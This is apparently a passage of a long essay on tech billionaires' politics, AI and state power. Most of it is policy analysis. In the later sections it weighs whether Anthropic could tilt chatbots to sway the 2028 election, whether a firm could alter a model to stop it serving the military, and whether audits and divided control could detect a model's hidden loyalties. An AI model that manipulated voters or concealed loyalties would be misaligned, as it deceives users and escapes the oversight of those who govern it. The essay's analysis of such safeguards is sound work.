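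The campaign was a good investment for billionaires as a group. If the union's estimate was right, the $378 million was less than 0.4 percent of what they stood to pay, so it paid off if it cut the tax's chance of passing by even half a percentage point. Thiel wrote in 2009 that educating the public was a fool's errand, but seventeen years later billionaires helped persuade a majority of voters in a heavily Democratic state to protect their fortunes.

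The money may not have decided the result, however. Governor Gavin Newsom and the state's largest teachers' union also opposed the tax, arguing that a single payment wouldn't fix the budget. Californians weren't against taxing the rich in general, since they approved a separate tax on high incomes in the same election, according to LAist's *Tax the rich — sometimes. California voters sent mixed signals with ballot measures* (2026). An income tax takes little from a founder whose wealth is in unsold shares, though.

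The donors' spending is the clearest support for Winters in the record, because they were defending wealth and had no obvious contract to win. It contradicts Karp and Zamiska less directly than it might seem to, since a state tax for hospitals and schools would not have paid for the army.

Not every billionaire objected. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia and had one of the largest potential bills, said in January 2026 that he was "perfectly fine" with the tax. He said he had chosen to live in Silicon Valley and would pay whatever taxes applied there.

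### Thiel's move to Argentina

Thiel was born in Germany and grew up mostly in the United States, where he became a citizen. New Zealand also made him a citizen in 2011, although he had spent only twelve days there. In *The global rich like Peter Thiel are eyeing the exit door*, Osmonbekov (2026) reports for *Fortune* that Thiel moved to Buenos Aires with his family in the summer of 2026, bought a mansion and met President Javier Milei, a self-described anarcho-capitalist. Argentina was then preparing to sell citizenship to foreign investors.

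Tax is a weak explanation for Thiel's move to Argentina. He would have to give up his American citizenship to escape federal income tax, and, as The Spectator points out, he could already avoid California's taxes by living in Florida. Argentina had its own wealth tax when Milei took office, though he has been cutting it.

New Lines Magazine's *What Is Peter Thiel up to in Argentina?* argues that Thiel's move is about political and economic control. His meetings with Milei are consistent with that but don't prove it. David Lesperance, a tax and immigration adviser quoted by Osmonbekov, tells clients to treat a foreign residence as fire insurance they may never use. He also says that people can move without moving their money. Thiel could therefore live under another government, but he would still need American courts to protect his shares in Palantir.

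### What separates the three accounts

| Evidence | What it records | Account it fits best | Why it isn't decisive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of founders, 2017 | What people say | None of them well | Few respondents were very rich or powerful |
| Leading the Future | What people fund | A state that serves them | Light rules would also suit someone who wants a weaker state |
| Public First | What people fund | A stronger state | Strict rules might hurt smaller rivals more |
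| DOGE's cuts | What people do | A state that serves them | Trump set many of the priorities |
| Palantir's contracts | What people profit from | A stronger state or one that serves them | Either aim would lead Palantir to sign |
| Campaign against Proposition 40 | What people fund | A weaker state | Someone who wants the state as a customer may dislike the tax too |
| Thiel's move | What people do | A weaker state, if any | It may only be a precaution |

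The weaker-state account fits the evidence best on taxes and worst on policing and defence. An investor can consistently want both low taxes and a strong army, so the accounts overlap more than their proponents suggest. The strongest evidence for Karp and Zamiska's account would be a technologist acting against their own interests to strengthen the government, for example by lobbying for a defence programme that only rivals could supply. Public First comes closest, because its donors are funding support for rules that would bind at least some of them.

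### How far Thiel can stand for the rest

Thiel's views are not typical of technologists. Only about a quarter of the founders in the 2017 survey wanted anything like a minimal state, and his religious argument against AI regulation has few prominent supporters in the industry. Hoffman has spent years funding Democrats, and Bill Gates has repeatedly called for higher taxes on people as rich as himself. Amodei pays for a campaign to regulate his own industry, and Huang accepted a tax that other billionaires spent hundreds of millions of dollars to stop.

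Thiel's spending is more representative. Like most of the powerful technologists who dislike the American state, he has invested far more in influencing and supplying it than in building an alternative. He reportedly gave the Seasteading Institute about $1.7 million over several years, but in 2021 and 2022 he gave $15 million to a group supporting the Senate campaign of JD Vance, his former employee, who is now vice president. His stake in Palantir, which supplies the government, is worth billions.

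## Whether AI strengthens central power or spreads it

Thiel's slogan about communist AI and libertarian crypto is a claim about technology, so his donations and contracts can't settle whether it is true. Part of the claim is that AI might let a government plan a whole economy. Economists have argued for more than a century about whether anyone could do that.

### Why prices are hard to replace

The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises (1920), in *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth*, argued that a socialist state could not work out what anything cost to make. He allowed that people would still trade consumer goods, and if they exchanged one cigar for five cigarettes, officials would have to respect that rate. But because the state would own every mine and machine, nobody would buy or sell them, and they would have no prices. Officials choosing between a steel bridge and a concrete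 one could count the tonnes of material and hours of work each required, but they couldn't tell which bridge used up less of what people valued.

The Polish economist Oskar Lange replied in the 1930s that a planning board could find prices by trial and error, raising the price of whatever ran short and lowering the price of whatever piled up.

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Friedrich Hayek (1945) argued that the hard part of central planning is collecting the necessary knowledge, before any calculation begins. Much useful knowledge is about a particular time and place, such as a shipper's knowledge of which steamers are about to sail half empty. To make statistics, officials have to lump unlike things together, which loses this knowledge. Prices let people act on it without reporting it. If a tin mine closes, tin becomes more expensive and manufacturers all over the world use less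 of it, though hardly any of them know why.

### What a faster computer would solve

A computer could certainly do the arithmetic. Suppose miners use 0.2 tonnes of steel for every tonne of coal they dig, and steelworkers burn 0.5 tonnes of coal for every tonne of steel. If everyone else wants 80 tonnes of steel and 50 of coal, the planner has two equations to solve:

steel = 80 + 0.2 × coal

coal = 50 + 0.5 × steel

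The answer is 100 tonnes of each. A real economy has millions of products. In his foreword to a 1990 edition of Mises's essay, Yuri Maltsev recounts the Soviet economist Nikolai Fedorenko's joke that even computers would need 30,000 years to work out a complete and consistent plan for a single year. A computer a million times faster would need eleven days, and the speed of the fastest supercomputers has grown more than a millionfold since the early 1990s.

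Calculating a plan faster doesn't help if the data are wrong. A mine manager who fears missing his target has a reason to ask for too much steel. If the managers claim to need 0.3 tonnes per tonne of coal, the planner will order about 112 tonnes of steel and send the mines almost 32, when they need only 21. Hayek asked Lange what would stop the heads of state enterprises from cheating. Cameras and sensors could catch some of them, so a planner with AI would depend less on managers' honesty than the Soviet planners did, although managers could also use AI to make their excuses more convincing.

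*Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026) examines a simulation that compares a planner with a market in an invented economy of 150 industries. On a score where lower is better, the planner averaged 0.10 and the market 0.31, and the planner did better in every simulated world. The paper explains why this proves little. The planner had information about which industries supplied which others, but the simulated firms didn't use it. In a typical world, about 41 percent of industries had no firm at all. The programmer had also fixed the planner's violations of people's rights at zero. A test found no advantage in lying, but it covered only one kind of exaggeration, under penalties chosen for the test.

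### Bigger companies, with prices around them

The strongest recent argument that AI strengthens central power is more modest. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) think AI gives a company's headquarters more reason to make decisions that it now leaves to local managers, because AI turns local know-how into data that headquarters can copy and lets headquarters handle far more data at once.

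Their model has N local managers, of whom headquarters can properly keep track of K. A manager working alone can achieve a fraction α of what her effort would yield in partnership with headquarters, and coordination multiplies the value of that effort by λ. Central ownership is sure to do better if

λ > (N / K) × (1 + α(N + 1) / (N − 1))

For example, a chain might have 100 cafés, with α at 0.2. If headquarters can keep track of only 20 cafés, coordination has to multiply the value of a manager's effort by more than 6 to guarantee that centralising is worthwhile. If AI lets headquarters keep track of all 100, a multiplier of just over 1.2 is enough.

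Their evidence is mostly about older computers. In the 1980s Mrs. Fields Cookies used software to tell each shop when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987. The share of sales going to the four largest American retailers rose from less than 15 percent in the 1970s to more than 40 percent today. Davidson and Rees-Mogg had expected microprocessors to favour small organisations, but in retail, at least, computers seem to have helped the big ones.

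This supports half of Thiel's claim. Walmart can plan what to stock partly because it can look up what suppliers and rival shops charge. A planner who replaced every company would have no outside prices to use. AI could therefore produce a few enormous companies without making a planned economy work.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also describe forces that favour local decisions. Signals between Earth and Mars take so long that a rover has to choose its own route, and a drone in combat may have only milliseconds to react. But a drone that picks its own route still belongs to the army. Local decisions spread power only if the person or machine making them can also refuse to serve the centre.

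### Products nobody had asked for

Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning*, a reply to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig among others, argues that some knowledge doesn't exist until somebody acts. Sony's market research found no demand for a tape player that couldn't record. Akio Morita launched the Walkman anyway in 1979, and people discovered they wanted one. No database could have held that preference beforehand, because people formed it by using the product.

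The Walkman is a good reason to doubt that any planner could calculate everything in advance. It is a weaker reason to think that only a market can discover what people will buy, since a planner with AI could put a thousand experimental products in a thousand towns and see what sold. The two systems would still differ in who bears the losses from mistakes and whether anyone can go ahead with an idea after it is refused. Morita could ignore his own surveys, and an inventor in a market can try another investor, but an inventor rejected by the planning board has nowhere else to take her idea.

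Cosmos Institute is less convincing when it treats human judgement as permanently beyond AI's reach. It concedes that cars now drive themselves, although the philosopher Michael Polanyi used driving as an example of a skill nobody could reduce to rules. AI will probably learn more such skills. Central control would still be hampered because people create some knowledge by choosing and have an incentive to lie about it.

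AI companies themselves disagree about whether AI strengthens central power or spreads it. In a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted by the blogger DBx (2026), Thinking Machines cites Hayek to argue against gathering everyone's knowledge into one centralised intelligence. The argument suits its business, which sells tools for customising models. The economist Daron Acemoglu, in a column reprinted by Khaleej Times as *Would AI-enabled communism work*, agrees that no language model could capture the dispersed knowledge Hayek described, but points out that a few corporations are centralising information anyway.

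### Computing power and cameras

Those corporations own most of the hardware. Konstantin Pilz and colleagues studied about 500 systems in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) and found that companies' share of the total computing power rose from 40 percent in 2019 to 80 percent in 2025. About three quarters of the computing power was in the United States and 15 percent was in China. These shares are rough, because the sample covers perhaps a tenth to a fifth of the world's total. The largest system in March 2025, built by Musk's company xAI, had 200,000 chips and cost about $7 billion. The cost of the leading system had been nearly doubling every year, and at that rate its successor in March 2026 would cost about $13 billion. Very few organisations can spend that much, and neither can most governments.

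Surveillance needs much less computing power than training the best models. In 1989 East Germany's secret police had about 91,000 full-time staff, one for every 180 people, and many of them read letters and listened to calls. Software now does much of that work at little cost. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Martin Beraja and colleagues found that Chinese local governments bought more face-recognition technology after protests, and that the purchases reduced later unrest. This is good evidence for Thiel's fear of a government that watches everyone, and it comes from a country where markets set most prices.

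### How far behind the open models are

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can run it and the developer can't switch it off. If such models stayed many years behind the best ones, the owners of expensive data centres would have AI largely to themselves. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models were about three months behind on average.

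Comparisons from 2026 show similar results for some tasks. Lawfare, a site on law and national security, describes an independent evaluation of Kimi 2.5, an open Chinese model released in late January. On structured cybersecurity tasks, the model was competitive with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which had come out six to nine weeks earlier. It was worse at finding and exploiting new weaknesses, which is harder and more dangerous.

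These gaps are between open models and the best ones on sale, and companies may keep stronger models back. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that when OpenAI prepared to release its Astra model in September 2026, it limited the most powerful hacking abilities to trusted testers at first. The public's access also depends on developers continuing to publish their models. A company that has spent billions on a model may decide to sell it instead, and the Chinese government could order its companies to stop publishing theirs. Models that people have already downloaded would keep working but soon fall behind newer ones.

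Using AI has become cheap much faster than building it. Stanford University estimates that the price of answers as good as those from the 2022 version of ChatGPT fell from $20 to 7 cents per million tokens (fragments of words) in under two years. Governments benefit too. According to *When AI leaves the lab*, British officials spent £13,000 on tokens in a month of looking for weaknesses in the systems of nine government organisations, or about £1,400 per organisation.

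### Small groups with cheap models

Cheap AI has produced something close to Davidson and Rees-Mogg's "cybersoldiers". In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) explains that attackers take software that security teams built to test their own defences and connect it to cheap open models or illegally resold access. The resulting agents search a network exhaustively, learn from failed attempts and can run without breaks.

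The NCSC found nothing new in the weaknesses the attacks exploited. AI saves labour, which can make an unprofitable attack profitable. If an attack takes $10,000 worth of a skilled hacker's time and one attempt in a hundred brings in $500,000, the average return is $5,000 and the hacker loses money. If an AI agent cuts the cost to $500, the same attack makes an average profit of $4,500 per attempt.

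Davidson and Rees-Mogg were probably right that returns to small-scale violence would rise, if violence includes extortion by computer. They also expected defence to gain on attack, but the early evidence points the other way. David Chismon, a technology chief at the NCSC, warned that AI would probably help attackers more than defenders, at least in the short term. That could change. Present attacks are noisy and easy to detect, the NCSC thinks ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all of them, and software makers are using AI to fix flaws at record rates. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, notes that in early November experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in step with the number of flaws discovered.

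The forecast of the state's decline depends on returns to large-scale violence having fallen, and none of this shows that they have. A gang that locks a hospital's computers can demand a ransom, but it can't tax the town or keep another gang out. States also use the same tools. The FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use Artex, the attack software that currently worries the NCSC most.

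The best models may also widen the gap between a gang and a government, because they may find attacks that nobody knows about, while cheap models let more people carry out known ones. On 1 December the NCSC announced "a significant step up in cyber capability", after two AI models solved the hardest hacking test Britain's AI Security Institute had built, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. A week earlier, the agency had said the tools criminals were using gave them no new capability.

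### The flaws Anthropic and OpenAI found

Cryptography was supposed to protect individuals whatever happened to the rest of computing. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In the joint statement published by Anthropic (2026), the companies say the flaws are in the underlying mathematics, have always existed, and pose no immediate threat to the public.

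The companies did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose. The government's warnings on 2 December were hard to reconcile. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports that three federal bodies together saw no immediate and widespread threat, while the National Security Agency, in a notice of its own, called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information.

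Anthropic and OpenAI say the US government's post-quantum standards remain sound. Cryptographers designed these standards to resist future quantum computers, and they rest on different mathematics. Both companies plan to move their own systems to them in the first half of 2027, years earlier than they had intended. CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026) described the companies' statement as a strong sign that no general collapse is coming.

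Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, published in July 2026, describes an attack, found using AI, that makes HAWK, a proposed post-quantum method for digital signatures, much less secure. It also describes an improved attack on a simplified version of AES, the most common cipher for scrambling data. Neither attack affected a system in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), thought AI had become good at this at almost the best possible time, because the world was already replacing its older cryptographic methods. Algorithms that survive AI's attacks will deserve more trust. Green made an exception for the case in which AI undermines all the hard problems that cryptographers rely on.

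### What this means for private money

Bitcoin depends on one of the older methods. An owner has a private key, which is a very large number, and a public key calculated from it using elliptic-curve mathematics. This calculation is easy, but no one has publicly shown a practical way to reverse it. Someone who could do so could work out the private key from any visible public key and spend the owner's money. The companies have not said whether their findings affect elliptic curves, so it is unclear whether the findings threaten bitcoin.

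If elliptic-curve cryptography did fail, many bitcoin addresses would have some protection because they show only a fingerprint of the public key until the owner spends from them. By common estimates, though, a quarter or more of all bitcoins are tied to public keys that are already visible.

Bitcoin could switch to post-quantum signatures, but less easily than a bank could. A bank's managers can order an upgrade, whereas bitcoin's developers have to persuade thousands of independent operators to accept new rules, and then every owner has to move their coins. The smallest signature under the main new standard is 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for bitcoin's most compact kind, so far fewer payments would fit in each block unless the rules changed again. Coins whose owners have died or lost their keys could never be moved, so the operators would have to either freeze them, which is the kind of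 confiscation bitcoin was meant to prevent, or leave them for thieves. A company that issues stablecoins could correct its records much more easily, so a serious flaw might push people towards private money that has somebody in charge.

Even a severe failure wouldn't end digital money. Bitcoin needs a way to sign payments more than it needs secrecy, since its record of payments is public, and one of the new standards is a method of signing that relies only on hash functions, the widely used functions that compute a short fingerprint of data. May's vision is more vulnerable. His anonymous traders have to agree on a secret over an open network without meeting, which requires the kind of mathematics now in doubt. A government that had stored their messages might also be able to read them years later.

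The forecast that wealth would become untaxable was already failing when the encryption still worked, so replacing the flawed methods won't rescue it. The discoveries undermine May's rule that encryption always wins. They also weaken the contrast between crypto and AI in Thiel's slogan, since whoever has the best AI may be the first to learn which cryptography is safe.

### Access, control and force

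Thiel's claim does not distinguish between access to AI, which is spreading, and control of the best AI, which is still concentrated. A small business or a criminal can rent a model that would have been the world's best a few months ago. But only a few companies can pay for the data centres behind the best AI, and they decide which abilities to release and to whom.

It is harder to judge whether AI centralizes or spreads the ability to use force. That ability also depends on soldiers, weapons, prisons and the money to pay for them, at least until machines replace most of the people involved. Small groups can do more damage than before, but governments can also watch more people with fewer staff. Everyone in a country could therefore have excellent AI on their phones and still be unable to hide from the police.

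The government has more force than the companies with the best AI. Anthropic and OpenAI apparently learned of the flaws before the government did, which would have been surprising back when intelligence agencies employed many of the world's best codebreakers. But the government they told can send police to either company, and neither company has the power to arrest anyone.

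## Whether a weaker state would limit concentrated power

The police who could stop an AI company's owner from seizing power could also take over the company's models for a president who had decided to ignore the next election. Libertarians worry more about the president and want the government to have fewer powers he could misuse. Their critics worry more about the owner and think a weaker government would remove his main obstacle.

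### The case for weakening the state

Governments have killed far more people than companies have. Stalin's and Mao's policies each starved millions, and both governments stopped people from fleeing the famines. The US government has about 1.3 million active-duty troops and its own prisons, while no AI company has an army. A libertarian therefore starts by asking how AI adds to the power of the state, which can already arrest people.

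Libertarians also distrust the obvious remedy, a regulator. In "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit, which economists call regulatory capture. Between 1950 and 1974, the US Civil Aeronautics Board, which decided who could fly between states, received 79 applications from companies that wanted to start scheduled airlines and approved none. Rules can also protect large AI companies without anyone intending it. If audits and resident inspectors cost each company $30 million a year, a company with $30 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on them, while a start-up with $60 million would spend half.

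Whoever runs the agency in twenty years might also misuse it. An AI regulator might know where every large data centre is, keep inspectors in the laboratories and have the power to stop a company from training a model. A president who wanted to stay in office illegally could appoint a loyal head, have the agency delay every company except a friendly one, and use that company's best model to hold on to power. Officials do find new uses for powers they already have. In a small example from 2025, the tax agency agreed to give people's addresses to immigration officers.

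This is a good argument against an agency with broad powers and one boss, but a weaker one for shrinking the whole state, because the same president would still command the army and the intelligence services if nobody regulated AI. Abolishing a captured agency also takes a working legislature. Congress passed the 1978 law that opened the airlines to competition and led to the Civil Aeronautics Board's closure in 1985.

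### Nozick's protection agencies

If the state couldn't restrain the owner of the strongest AI, rival companies might, but Nozick's reply to the anarchists gives a reason to doubt that they would for long.

Nozick imagined a place with no state, where people hire private agencies to protect them. Eventually, clients of two agencies quarrel. If the agencies fight and one usually wins, the loser's clients switch to the winner. If each wins close to its own headquarters, people move or change agencies until each territory has only one. If the two are evenly matched and tired of fighting, they agree to obey a common judge. In all these cases, nearly everyone in an area ends up under one system, which he called the dominant protective association. He thought this happens because protection, unlike most products, is much less useful when a competitor's is stronger, since the weaker agency loses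 when their clients quarrel.

The dominant agency then forbids outsiders from punishing its clients by methods it considers unreliable. Nozick held that it must compensate those outsiders, most simply by protecting them too, and that doing so makes it a minimal state.

Nozick's argument also suggests that a monopoly on force would soon return if the state disappeared. The new monopolist would have a moral duty to compensate outsiders, but no one could force it to do so. If having the strongest AI determined which protection agency won a conflict, the company that controlled that AI might quickly become dominant, and its customers would have no comparable agency to switch to.

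The economist David Friedman, Patri Friedman's father, disagrees. He argues that fighting is so expensive that agencies would sign arbitration agreements in advance, and that many of them could coexist, as car makers do. One of his examples is medieval Iceland, which had laws and courts from about 930 but no king, army or police. About forty chieftains offered protection, and a farmer could leave one for another. This lasted more than three centuries. But by the 1200s a handful of families had gained control of most of the chieftaincies and were fighting one another, and in 1262 Icelanders began to accept the rule of Norway's king. Friedman can point out that competition lasted longer than most constitutions have, but it ended as Nozick would expect. Iceland's chieftains also had similar weapons, whereas companies would not if one had far better AI.

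The English East India Company came closer to the kind of ruler that critics of private power fear. By 1803 it had an army of about 260,000 men, roughly twice the size of Britain's, and it taxed and governed much of India for its shareholders. A libertarian would point out that it owed its trading monopoly to a royal charter. But when the company needed a government loan in 1773, Parliament used the occasion to start supervising it, and in 1858 Britain took over its territories. A strong state had ended the company's power, but Indians still had a ruler they couldn't remove.

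### A strong state and a strong society

The economist Daron Acemoglu and the political scientist James Robinson built a theory around this problem in *The Narrow Corridor* (2019). They define liberty as living without fear of violence or domination from anyone. A state that dominates its society, which they call the Despotic Leviathan, takes liberty away. The lack of a state, the Absent Leviathan, can also take it away, because feuds, local strongmen or rigid customs may control people instead.

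Acemoglu and Robinson think liberty survives in a narrow corridor where the state is strong enough to enforce the law and society is organised enough to control the state. In ancient Athens, one of their examples, the reforms of Cleisthenes made the government better organised, and Athenians also gained the power to exile a man for ten years by popular vote if they thought he was becoming dangerous. The state and society each have to keep developing as the other does. They call this the Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run just to stay in the same place.

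It is easier to tell whether a country was in the corridor afterwards than beforehand. If a democracy collapses, someone can always say that its society had been too weak, so the theory needs measures of strength that don't depend on the outcome. The theory still helps here because it separates how capable the state is from how well citizens can control it, two questions that libertarians and their critics tend to merge. Citizens don't become better organised just because the state loses capacity, and giving it more doesn't make officials obey them.

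AI could upset the balance between state and society by making the state stronger or society weaker. Police could use AI to watch a whole city, while the people they watched gained little from it. Automation would also weaken strikes, one of the main ways a society restrains its rulers.

### Four combinations of state and AI

In this table, a strong state is one that can enforce its laws, whether it does a lot or a little. AI is concentrated if a few companies or officials control the best systems, and dispersed if many independent groups have systems nearly as good.

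| State and AI | Who could check the owners of AI | Who could check the government | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong state, concentrated AI | Courts, police, regulators and rival companies | Courts, voters, and companies that refuse to help | The government and the companies combine |
| Strong state, dispersed AI | The same, plus many competitors | Courts, voters, and citizens with AI of their own | Surveillance in the name of stopping misuse |
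| Weak state, concentrated AI | A few rivals, if there are any | The companies, easily | A company becomes the government |
| Weak state, dispersed AI | Other groups with similar AI | Almost anyone | Gangs and feuds, until somebody wins |

In *The Sovereign Individual*, Davidson and Rees-Mogg hoped for something like a weak state with dispersed AI, as did May. Everyone could then resist everyone else, but a person without money or friends would have nobody to call for help. If Nozick is right about protection agencies, the arrangement also wouldn't last, because the groups people formed for protection would merge or one would defeat the rest.

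The United States today is closest to having a strong state and concentrated AI, although open models are only a few months behind the best ones. Weakening the government now would leave AI just as concentrated, at least at first. The order of events therefore matters for the libertarian case, because a weaker state would be much less risky if AI had already spread.

Ending the defence contracts and rules that favour large companies would reduce the concentration of power somewhat. But leading data centres would still cost billions of dollars, so a small state would face a few very large companies.

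A strong state with dispersed AI looks best for liberty, provided that courts and voters really can restrain the government.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the US government and one of those companies, Anthropic, tested how far each could restrain the other. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), the company wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon wanted to use them for all lawful purposes. In February 2026 President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of endangering national security and designated it a supply-chain risk, a label Congress had created mainly to address sabotage by foreign adversaries.

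The Pentagon had used two separate legal powers to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In August a federal judge in California ruled that one of the designations was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design to prevent it from performing national-security functions" (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems, and defence contractors can't use it in their work for the Pentagon. Anthropic said it might seek further review.

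The dispute supports much of what libertarians say about the state. Anthropic tried to limit surveillance, and officials responded by using a security power, which went well beyond finding another supplier. But even Nozick's minimal state could have done this, because the power belonged to the defence department, which a minimal state would still have. Shrinking the pension system or abolishing the environmental regulator would not have protected the company.

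Katsas also has reason to worry, because a company that can quietly change a model after an army has come to depend on it has power over that army, whatever the company's motives. People who approve of Anthropic's limits might not approve if a chief executive wanted the opposite ones.

A company's refusal matters more when fewer companies can supply the same thing. If five companies sell similar models and one refuses, the government can buy from the other four. If only one company has a good enough model, its refusal could stop an illegal order, but it could also stop a lawful one, and voters cannot replace its board. Anthropic won part of the dispute in court, but the ruling would not have helped the company if the government had been too weak to make its own defence department obey a judge.

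### Thiel on the 2028 election

At Aspen on 30 June, Thiel worried about a company rather than the government. He called Anthropic a "woke liberal company" that was "winning the AI race", and said it could use its models to "rig the elections in 2028". These quotations come from *Billionaire Tech Mogul Peter Thiel Warns Woke AI Company Anthropic Could Rig* (Kew, 2026), an article in The Gateway Pundit, a partisan site with a record of publishing false stories, so they deserve some caution. According to the same article, Thiel thought Anthropic could "completely outwit" any attempt by Musk to oppose it through X. Anthropic declined to comment and pointed to an earlier post on election integrity and political bias.

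Kew reports no evidence that Anthropic plans anything of the kind. "Rig" could also mean either changing the count or persuading voters. Changing the count would be hard, because thousands of local offices run American elections and many of them keep paper ballots. A company could more easily persuade voters by tilting its chatbot's answers on political questions, but users could compare those answers with a rival's, and journalists could test the chatbot by asking the same question about both parties.

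The possibility still deserves attention, and it is awkward for Thiel. If he is right, private competition has already failed, since even the world's richest man, with his own social network and AI company, couldn't stop Anthropic, and only the state is left to do it. Yet Tuddenham reported that Thiel, in his Nashville lectures, presented AI regulation as a step towards a "one world government". A national law that let outsiders check chatbots for political bias would be a very small step in that direction, and it would deal with the danger he described.

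### Amodei's proposals and the charge of capture

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was by then asking for more regulation. His June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compared politicians' slowness to that of Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a law that would require companies training the most capable models to assess their risks, submit to outside tests and audits, and let independent evaluators work inside their offices. The government could block risky training, and a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still considers a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

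The proposals met with a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026). David Sacks, an investor who worked with Thiel at PayPal and now advises Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture" (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, 2026). Sacks had already suggested in September that a researcher's resignation from Anthropic, which had set off new calls for AI rules, was "orchestrated" (Hallas, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*, 2026). Joe Lonsdale argued the same month that groups campaigning for stronger rules, with money from people close to Anthropic and at OpenAI, could help a few leading companies shape those rules. Lonsdale owns a stake in Anthropic (Brock, *Anthropic investor Lonsdale says AI firms stoking fear to sway policy*) and would profit if the rules protected it. This makes his complaint more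 credible, though he also founded a venture capital firm, 8VC, whose other investments might lose.

Whether the plan would protect Anthropic depends mostly on which companies it covers. Audits would burden start-ups if they had to pay for them too, but if the law applied only to the few companies with the strongest models, only those companies would pay. The 90-day waiting period could even help their smaller rivals, because an exempt company three months behind could nearly catch up while the leaders waited. The power to block training carries a greater risk of capture, because an official who can stop one company's model and let another's continue could sell favourable decisions.

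Sacks's charge also applies when there is no law. On 29 September, four days after the appeals court ruled against Anthropic, Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's preferred term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* counts four layers of oversight, including internal and outside audits and scrutiny by company boards, and reports that the White House was considering whether to make the accord binding. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up one of its terms as "police yourselves".

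A libertarian might welcome promises that need no new agency, but it is hard to call a company's promise entirely voluntary when the government receiving it has just spent seven months trying to keep that company's product out of defence work. A president can also press companies to keep such promises without asking Congress or a judge. People who fear private power have a different concern, which is that the companies can stop complying. When Trump set up an AI working group by executive order in June, Anthony Aguirre, who heads a group that campaigns on the dangers of AI, called the order a step in the right direction but warned that "voluntary frameworks are not enough" (Future of Life Institute's *FLI President on the White House Executive Order* (2026)).

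Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January and could pass an AI bill, though the White House may resist.

### Safeguards against both dangers

Some safeguards would make it harder for either a company or a government to take over.

Outside auditors can test a model for dangerous abilities and for hidden loyalties to the company or to a president. Their reliability depends heavily on who pays them. In 2000 Arthur Andersen earned $52 million from the energy company Enron, more than half of it for work other than auditing, and it approved accounts that concealed huge debts. An AI auditor should therefore not depend on the company for other business, or on one official for its licence. If it reports to Congress and the courts as well as to the president, the president can't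 easily suppress its findings.

Under divided control, several people or bodies would have to agree before anyone could use a very powerful system for something dangerous, such as directing weapons or changing the model's loyalties. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a plotter has captured any one of three bodies. If all three must agree and the chances are independent, the plotter has a 0.1 percent chance of controlling the decision. If any two are enough, the chance rises to 2.8 percent, but one stubborn body can no longer block everything. If the president appoints all three, the chances aren't independent, and the plotter's chance of control could be close to 10 percent.

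Congress could limit how the government uses AI by requiring a warrant before police use it to search people's records and by forbidding systems that carry out illegal orders. The limits Anthropic wanted in its contract would have applied only to the Pentagon's use of Claude. A law would cover every supplier's models and would also address the complaint that a company was setting military policy.

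Wide access to AI through open models and competing suppliers lets citizens check what officials and companies tell them, but it also helps criminals, as the recent cyberattacks show. As a possible compromise, a company could give its most dangerous new abilities first to people who defend hospitals and power grids, and release them more widely later. Whoever chooses the first recipients would then hold a power that also needs scrutiny.

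| Safeguard | Libertarians of Nozick's kind | Critics of private power, such as Cohen and Slobodian | Advocates of military AI, such as Karp and Zamiska |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside audits | Yes, if private and voluntary | Yes, if the law requires them | Probably, if they keep secrets and don't cause long delays |
| Divided control | Yes, for the government's systems | Yes, for companies' systems too | Only if commanders can still act quickly |
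| Limits on government use | Yes | Yes | If elected politicians set them, not suppliers |
| Wide access | Yes | Yes, but not as a substitute for regulation | Not if rivals such as China benefit |

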